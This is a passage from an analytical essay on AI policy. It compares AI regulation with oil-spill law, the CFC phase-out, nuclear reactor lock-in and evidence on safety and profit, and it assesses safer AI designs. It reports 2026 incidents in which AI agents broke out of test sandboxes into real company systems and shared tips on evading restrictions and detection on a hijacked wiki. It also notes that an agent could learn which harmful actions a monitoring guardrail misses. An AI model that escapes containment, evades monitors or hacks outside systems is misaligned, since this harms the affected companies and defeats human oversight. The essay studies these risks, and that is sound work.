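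Kraus attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, but also to rivalry with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, a year before Trump's election, as its start-up Mistral was growing. At the national level, the alarm of 2023 lasted about two years, though some American states kept passing AI laws.

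### The incidents and warnings of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Researchers later found that the company had kept quiet about an earlier episode. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection.

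Other companies had similar problems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, as CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

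That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Several Anthropic employees supported the post. One of them, the safety lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

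On September 29, the leading companies signed a White House accord that left them largely to police themselves. The New York Times published a report on OpenAI the same day. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the report revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the July breach did not surprise everyone at OpenAI, and it looks more like a failure of management than bad luck.

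By this point, the public was worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on October 8, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) discusses a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures do not show that the incidents caused the worry, and people who are worried may not vote on the issue.

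Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds that AI seems to have decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. It still considers strong legislation much more likely than before, partly because campaign groups that favored safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

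In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was strong by December 2026. Several companies had similar failures within months of each other, so none could easily dismiss its own as a freak accident. Insiders and the public were both alarmed. But the break-ins produced no pictures like those of the wrecked tanker in Alaska. They were also easier to hide, and outsiders depended heavily on the companies to learn about them. OpenAI's episode with the wiki, for example, stayed out of public view until researchers found it.

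The politics had improved but were still divided. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Trump, who praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" in September, can veto what it passes. Candidates campaigned mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could address all of those complaints without changing how companies test and contain their most capable models.

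The proposals were the least settled part. Lawmakers and companies had plenty of ideas for bills, but they still disagreed about whether a federal AI law should override state ones. Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law was enough on its own to delay the oil law for years, and it has helped to block a privacy law ever since.

### Whether it takes a disaster

These cases show that an industry can change without a disaster. The European Union had its privacy law ready before the Equifax breach became public. Governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 because of a product launch and some warnings. OpenAI paused part of its training and began to monitor its models more closely after the break-ins of 2026, which were serious but far from catastrophic.

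A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Congress may need the kind of pressure that followed the Exxon Valdez spill to impose a lasting cost on a powerful industry. Without a disaster, governments mostly produced voluntary codes and new institutes, which the next government could rename or ignore. OpenAI's pause was voluntary too. But a disaster is not enough by itself, as the spills of the 1970s and the Equifax breach show.

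Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan for AI. Congress could take 14 years to deal with oil spills because each spill, however bad, left the country able to try again. If the first real AI disaster is a loss of control or an engineered disease, there may be much less opportunity to learn from it.

### Haste and forgetting

A law passed within weeks of a disaster may be badly made. Duncan Smith, a Republican lawyer who worked on the 1990 act, told Mulkern he feared Congress would rush its response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then spend years correcting the mistakes. An industry lawyer recalled that in 1990 Congress had thought it "better to get it right than get out fast."

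Even that careful law was best suited to the kind of accident that had prompted it. The act did a great deal about tankers, but it capped damages for spills from offshore wells at $75 million. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Mulkern that Bush had threatened to veto the act unless it included a cap. A well later blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Averaged over the decade, it released about 57,000 tonnes of oil a year by the National Academies' estimate, more than ten times what tankers and barges had spilled annually in the 1990s. The damages far exceeded the cap, although BP said it would pay them in full.

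An AI law written in response to the 2026 break-ins could go wrong in a similar way. It might set strict rules for sealing off security tests, which companies now have good reasons to improve even without a law, and do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a regulator update the rules, but a regulator's rules are also easier to undo. The National Academies note that some offshore drilling regulations introduced after Deepwater Horizon have changed from one administration to the next.

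Taking more time has its own risk, because attention fades. The oil bill stalled within months of the Exxon Valdez spill, and new spills helped revive it. By the time new members of Congress arrive, almost six months will have passed since the Hugging Face breach. Supporters of an AI law can't control when the next incident comes, but they can have a draft ready and settle the argument over state laws before then.

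## Replacing the technology with a safer kind

A law against a dangerous product is easier to pass when companies have a safer one to sell instead. Several groups are trying to design AI that is safer from the start, which they hope could replace today's general models and agents. Its chances depend partly on how well it works and partly on how much people have already invested in the current technology.

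### How lock-in happens

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models buyers who choose, one after another, between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A technology may improve this way because its makers learn from experience or because its users benefit from each other. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of track gauge. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

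Suppose half of AI buyers mainly want speed, half mainly want caution, and they arrive in random order. The table gives invented values for what each kind of buyer would get from two rival technologies.

| Buyer | Value of the fast technology | Value of the safe technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wants speed | 10, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of it | 6, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of it |
| Wants caution | 6, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of it | 10, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of it |

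At first, all the buyers follow their own taste. But if enough early buyers happen to prefer speed that the fast technology gets five purchases ahead, even a cautious buyer gets more from it, and nobody buys the safe one again. The safe technology could win in the same way. From a level start, each has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 25 purchases on average for one of them to win. If the fast technology starts three purchases ahead, its chance is 80%. Arthur had pointed out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which used an earlier version of the model, that small early events do not always average out.

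Reversing the result also gets more expensive as the lead grows. When the fast technology is five buyers ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 will win back a cautious buyer. When it is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 96. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to dislodge a dominant technology, even an inferior one. Buyers who try to guess which technology will win can make things worse by joining the likely winner early. Companies have used the theory to their advantage. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

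The AI industry is locked in to general models and agents much more strongly than to any one company that makes them. A business can usually replace one company's model with another's with modest changes to its software. Replacing general models and agents altogether would be much harder, because chipmakers design chips for them, engineers have spent their careers on them, and investors have paid for data centers to run them.

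### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. If they lose the water, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and can melt unless pumps bring in more water.

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the eventual dominance of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Westinghouse, which had built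 the Nautilus's reactor, adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

Westinghouse and General Electric sold power stations at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost a lot of money on them, but each order gave them experience that makers of other reactors lacked. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light-water reactors in 1969. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water.

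Some other designs cope better with a loss of cooling. On April 3, 1986, engineers in Idaho disabled the emergency shutdown system of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor, and switched off its coolant pumps at full power. The reactor's materials expanded as they heated up, which slowed the chain reaction until the reactor shut down without damage. Congress ended the program in 1994. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut the power to the cooling systems of a helium-cooled plant at Shidao Bay, and its two reactors cooled down naturally.

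These tests do not prove that the rival designs are safer in every respect. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, was out of service for much of its short life because of problems such as water leaks, and its owner closed it in 1989. Utilities had reasons other than lock-in to prefer a technology they knew. But engineers had few chances to fix the early faults of the rival designs, while they could learn from hundreds of light-water plants.

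Accidents did not displace light-water reactors either. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US plant owners added equipment, retrained operators and began to inspect one another's plants. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had a graphite moderator, so the explosion did little to discredit light-water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International found that pressurized-water reactors, the main type of light-water reactor, had an even stronger hold on the market afterwards.

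### The end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were originally the safer technology. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs, which chemists at General Motors developed around 1930, were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and used them to clean circuit boards.

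In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, had said it would stop making CFCs if credible science showed they endangered health. The company looked for substitutes during the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new restrictions seemed unlikely.

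In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The following year DuPont publicly supported international limits. It also said that substitutes were possible within about five years, but that neither customers nor governments had given it enough reason to develop them. Governments gave it that reason in September 1987, when they agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

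DuPont still thought a complete ban went too far. On March 4, 1988, it turned down a request from three US senators to stop producing CFCs. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and on March 24 DuPont announced it would phase CFCs out.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The treaty was going to shrink the market anyway, and DuPont was better placed than smaller producers to develop substitutes, which it could sell at a higher price. An international rule also prevented foreign competitors from continuing to sell CFCs while DuPont gave them up.

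The first substitutes, HCFCs, contained hydrogen, which made most of them break down before they reached the stratosphere. HFCs, which followed, contained no chlorine. Some customers managed without either. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. From 1990 the United States taxed the main CFCs at $1.37 a pound, more than the chemicals had cost, and the rate rose over time. Governments tightened the treaty until rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change.

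Countries have since phased out almost 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls. Solomon and colleagues (2016) found that the ozone hole in September, the month when chlorine's effect is easiest to see, had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometers since 2000. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

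Monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. But the HFCs used as substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

### Why CFCs went and light-water reactors stayed

Refrigerator owners don't care which gas keeps their food cold. To switch gases, manufacturers had to change seals, oils and compressors, but they could sell the same appliance to the same customers. A utility that switched reactor types had to find new suppliers, fuel and trained operators for a plant that might run for 40 years.

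Who would profit also mattered. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product. General Electric and Westinghouse had invested in light-water reactors, and a switch to reactors cooled by helium or sodium would have helped their competitors.

Finally, governments put a growing burden on CFCs but never on light-water reactors as a type. Regulators demanded safer light-water plants but did not tell utilities to buy a different kind. US licensing rules developed around light-water reactors, so a company with another design also had to show how the rules applied to it. The benefit of switching reactors was also harder to see. Scientists could measure chlorine in the air year by year, but a reactor with a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year will probably look no different over its lifetime from one with a one-in-10,000 chance.

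AI agents are in some ways a harder case than either. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, while frontier companies have staked most of their business on general models and agents. Customers also buy agents for their ability to act independently, which is the source of much of the danger.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, blames current training methods for some of that danger. Engineers first train a model to continue human writing, which may teach it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and then reward it for getting results. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio examines why agents misbehaved in the incidents of 2026. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced an alternative, Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without having goals of its own.

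*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safer kind of AI would work, starting with relabeling the training data. If someone writes on a web page that a bridge is safe, the data would record that this person wrote it on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and computed results would count as facts.

Engineers would then train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its possible explanations for why the author called the bridge safe would have to include that the bridge really is safe, alongside others, such as that the builder paid the author. Users could then ask whether the bridge will hold, rather than what people usually write about it. The training target is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give after seeing all the data.

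Training must also not depend on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. If engineers rewarded a model whenever a bank failed as the model had predicted, it might learn that a confident public warning can start a run on the bank and so come true. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data. Engineers could add later events to the data for a future version, but they could not choose between versions based on their effects on the world.

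The predictor could then serve as a guardrail for other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would estimate how much the patch would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing, and block it if the increase exceeded a set limit. If the patch raised the chance of a serious outage from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the odds would roughly double, and a guardrail that allowed at most a 50% increase would block it.

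Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group predictors by overall accuracy. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

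Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a large harm would require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it would have to misjudge 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake (a figure they call illustrative), and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. But mistakes by AI models are often related. A predictor that wrongly believed flattery is harmless, for example, might misjudge most of those messages. The theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption there is no comparable figure for R.

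They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, and the absence of such a reward removes one obvious way for an AI system to acquire dangerous aims. But there could still be an accidental link between what training rewards and what is dangerous. Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove it right.

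The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. These gaps matter for a guardrail. If a company trained an agent to get tasks done while a guardrail monitored it, the agent could learn which harmful actions the guardrail fails to recognize and lets through, even if the guardrail is perfectly honest.

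### From predictor to product

Nobody has yet reported building a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabeling the data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it, and they leave the main experiments to future work. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, lists on its research page an experiment on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals. This result may help show whether models can detect that they are in training, but the experiment does not test the Scientist AI design.

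LawZero is small but growing. It started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave it computing power to train and test parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero press release, 2026), though OpenAI's chip deal with AMD alone is many times larger.

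We also don't know how much capability, time or money a company would have to give up to make a system safer. A guardrail that carefully evaluates each action could add more to computing costs than the roughly 20% that OpenAI's monitoring adds. False alarms might be a bigger problem. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions to finish a job and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 in 200, only 37% of jobs will run without interruption. For 98% of jobs to run without interruption, the guardrail could wrongly block only about 1 in 10,000 actions.

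A customer who wants a program written and tested will not be satisfied with a forecast of whether it would work. For now, LawZero is leaving other companies to build the agents. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that it first aims to build a tool that attaches to existing commercial models, though one of its executives said it might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. This gives LawZero a much better chance of finding customers, but it adds to the current paradigm instead of replacing it. Light-water reactors were similarly made safer with extra pumps and better training, which made them harder to replace.

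People could also build an agent out of the predictor. Ordinary software could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, and argue that any goal-seeking would then happen in software that people can read and audit. But their proof does not cover such agents, so a company that sold one would have to make a new case for its safety.

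Performance may be the hardest part. Frontier companies have improved their agents largely through trial-and-error training, which the design rules out for the predictor. LawZero is betting that a system that learns only to explain and predict can keep up, which will be hard to judge until someone trains a large version.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed that developers prove a system is safe before using it. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of failure is below a certain limit.

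For example, an AI system might control a power line that can safely carry 100 megawatts and is now carrying 80. The specification is that the load must never go above 100. According to the world model, demand can push the load up by as much as 10 megawatts before the controller can react. The verifier would reject a controller that might add 15 megawatts, since the total could reach 105, and approve one that never adds more than 10. But if a heat wave pushed demand up by 20 while the approved controller added 10, the line would overload even though the proof contained no error, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate.

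Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop the approach through a program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan was for AI to help experts write world models and specifications, then produce solutions with proofs that people could check. ARIA chose applications such as energy networks, where engineers already have good equations and mistakes are expensive.

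Engineers have shown that parts of this approach work on small systems. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of neural networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models have billions of parameters, so supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly hope to check what a model produces, such as a plan or a program, without explaining the model itself.

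The main drawback of this safer approach is its limited scope, because experts have to describe each area of use and the AI can do only what the description covers. A power company may accept that limit, since it would never let a controller act outside set rules. Someone who wants an assistant to answer email, book travel and negotiate with suppliers would need a world model that includes other people's behavior, and no one knows how to write one that could support a safety proof.

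### Narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a general agent, by using many separate services, each with a limited task, time and resources. To develop a drug, one service might predict the shape of a protein, another suggest molecules that bind to it, and a third look for side effects, while people chose among the results. Even AI research could be divided this way, so that the services improved without any of them having a long-term aim.

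This is the only one of the three ideas with successful products. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write an email or break into a computer. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

Narrow AI systems can still be harmful. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had modified a drug-discovery model, which normally avoided toxic molecules, to generate them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Narrow services reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system much more than they reduce misuse.

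The commercial objection is that someone has to connect the services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete other systems because a system that decides for itself what to look up, calculate or try next will be faster than one that waits for a person. General models have also outperformed specialized ones on the specialized tasks. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced a language model trained partly on decades of its own documents, and within months OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several standard financial tests. Today's agents use narrow tools such as calculators and search engines, but the agents decide when to use them, a decision Drexler wanted to leave with people.

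### Cheap proofs and cheap code

For a long time, the best argument against guaranteed safe AI was the amount of work that proofs require. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and proving that the code does what its designers specified took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. At that rate, a program of half a million lines would need more than a thousand person-years. By late 2026, AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer had checked, and agents were rewriting programs of that size within weeks. Verified software could become affordable for many more companies.

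An early use of proofs about software might be to contain AI models. The models that got out of OpenAI's sandbox in July exploited weaknesses in ordinary software, and a sandbox is small and well defined enough that proving it secure is realistic. An AI system could write both the software and the proof without anyone having to trust it, because a simple, independent program can check the proof.

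Making proofs easier to produce helps less with the other two parts of the approach, the specification and the world model. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a specification, but it can't determine whether the specification is what people wanted. For a task such as running an office, it would be hard to define what counts as harm even if proofs took no effort. The world model may also be wrong. Proofs about software usually assume that the processor works as described, but in 2018 researchers revealed that flaws in most modern processors, known as Spectre and Meltdown, could leak secrets even from programs with no errors in them.

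Coding agents may also weaken lock-in. Part of a dominant technology's value comes from the software people have written to work with it, and if agents can rewrite that software in a few weeks, it becomes less of a reason to stay. In the example based on Arthur's model, each earlier buyer might then add half a point of value instead of a whole one. The fast technology would have to be nine buyers ahead, instead of five, before cautious buyers gave up on the safe one. But the existing chips and data centers would still be a reason to stay. The established companies can also use coding agents, and they have the best ones.

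### What a safer design would need

A safer design would first have to perform nearly as well as the old one on what buyers care about. HFCs, for example, kept food as cold as CFCs did. Guaranteed safe AI might meet that standard in engineering and software, where buyers already want proof that something works. Narrow services have done so in parts of science. None of the three candidates is yet a close substitute for a general agent.

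Safer AI would also need a first market that could support it while it was still worse or more expensive. The Navy was that market for light-water reactors. Hospitals, banks and power companies might be the first market for safer AI, since an agent's mistakes could cost them a great deal. Governments might be too, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in an alliance meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology. A government that wants an alternative to American AI may accept a wait and lower performance that few companies would.

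A safer design that performs well and finds a first market might still remain a niche product, as helium-cooled reactors have for decades. To displace general agents, it would probably need a rule or price that made them more expensive, such as a tax, a requirement to insure against the harm they cause, or a requirement for evidence of safety before sale that is harder to meet with general agents. Such a rule could come before the substitute is ready. DuPont put its full effort into replacing CFCs only when it expected governments to restrict them. Frontier companies have far more money and computing power than LawZero, and they might likewise develop a safer design if they expected to be unable to sell the old one.

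## What a financial crash or cheaper rivals would do

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors to help pay for chips and data centers, so a financial crash would slow them down. They would train fewer large models, and weaker companies might close. But slowing down would not necessarily make companies more careful. No frontier company has been through a severe slump, so the best evidence on how money affects safety comes from airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants.

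### When money runs short

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared profits and accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not lower the profit figure used to explain it. The statistical model controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

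Good management might explain both higher profits and fewer accidents. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, and the link between profit and safety got stronger. But the main estimate is imprecise, and the link was clearest among the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise cash, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

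A later study by Madsen found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target, according to Brigham Young University, which announced the results. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below target. Managers just short of a target may be the most tempted to cut safety spending to reach it.

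Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. A typical increase in a company's debt (one standard deviation, relative to its assets) went with 5.6% more injuries the following year. This does not prove that debt causes injuries. Heavy machinery, for example, is dangerous and also makes good collateral for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

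- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those that had such profits.
- Credit markets froze in August 2007, so companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to replace it.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell, which changed how much money oil producers could put into their other businesses.

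Workplace injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%, though they had to estimate how much cash each event was worth. The financial crisis is the event most like an AI crash, but the test based on it is the weakest, because the workplaces it compared were in different industries and their injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis. Still, the pattern was the same across three unrelated events, which would be an odd coincidence if it were misleading.

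Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and nobody can identify the accidents it prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, which investigators blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more say over costs.

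### When money is plentiful

A boom can be dangerous too, because stopping work to be careful loses more money when the work is worth more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in American metal mines, using about three decades of world prices for 16 metals. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. Inspectors also found 0.13% more violations of safety rules.

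A higher price also gives a mine more cash, which should make it safer. To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues studied companies whose mines produced different metals. If silver becomes more expensive, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on equipment at both, but an hour of lost work at the gold mine costs no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines reduced injuries at a given mine by about 0.02%. Extra cash made mines safer, but when a mine's own metal became more valuable, the pressure to dig it up faster outweighed this benefit.

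If the effect works equally in both directions, a 20% fall in the price of a mine's metal would reduce injuries by about 3%. This suggests that an ordinary slump could make an industry safer, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a collapse that threatens to close the mine.

Nuclear power is another reason for optimism. US utilities used to sell electricity at prices regulators set to cover their costs. Starting in the late 1990s, many states introduced competition, and 48 of the country's 103 reactors went to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned changes in power,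 even though they produced more electricity.

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses large profits whenever it is shut down. Hausman thinks this is why the new owners took care. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

Lei and Tsai reexamined the data on unplanned reactor shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safer conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors measurably more dangerous. Neither side could measure the chance of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare. Hausman also warns that fear of a shutdown encourages safety only if a strong regulator can order one. An owner about to close a plant, she adds, may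 skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect.

### What a slump would do to AI companies

OpenAI's annualized revenue (a short period's revenue, such as a month's, projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Its operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost in its entire existence, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI was trying to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures,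 according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic was in a much stronger position. It raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By December 4, its shares were 45% above the offer price.

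Even OpenAI was not close to running out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion, which would last almost three years at the current rate. If its revenue halved and it cut no spending, it would use up roughly $70 billion a year and run out in less than two years. OpenAI would more likely cancel data centers and large training runs well before then. Google could hold out longer because it has a profitable advertising business.

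Bad news about one company also affects its suppliers. The day after the Journal's report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an earlier fall in AI shares, in October, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought.

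Nobody has measured how changes like these affect safety at AI companies, so we have to infer the effects from other industries. As in the mines, a slump would make some safety work cheaper. During a boom, a chip that runs a safety experiment could be serving a paying customer instead. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips while the company was growing fast. If customers left and OpenAI still had contracts for the computing power, giving some of it to safety researchers would cost little in lost sales. But the company might instead cancel those contracts to save cash, and then the researchers would gain nothing.

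A slump could also leave AI products more reliable while companies did less to prevent a catastrophe. A company in a slump would have a strong reason to avoid losing more customers because of faulty agents. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and would not want another breach before then. Both motives resemble the reactor owner's fear of a shutdown. But a company short of cash could cut research on more distant dangers without anyone outside noticing.

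A company close to bankruptcy may also gamble. Suppose it owes lenders $10 billion and will be worth $8 billion if it is careful, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. If it instead rushes out an untested model, it has a 30% chance of being worth $20 billion and a 70% chance of being worthless. The gamble lowers the company's expected value to $6 billion, even before counting any harm to the public. But its shareholders would prefer it, because a 30% chance at the $10 billion left after repaying lenders is worth $3 billion to them on average.

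The effect therefore depends heavily on how bad the slump is. A mild one might reduce the rush to release models without threatening any company's survival, although Madsen's results suggest that narrowly missing a target is also dangerous. In a severe one, companies would have less cash and less to lose. OpenAI's large reserves make it more like Rose's big airlines than the small ones. But the United States has no AI regulator equivalent to the federal inspectors who watched the big airlines closely, or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a reactor.

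### DeepSeek's arrival

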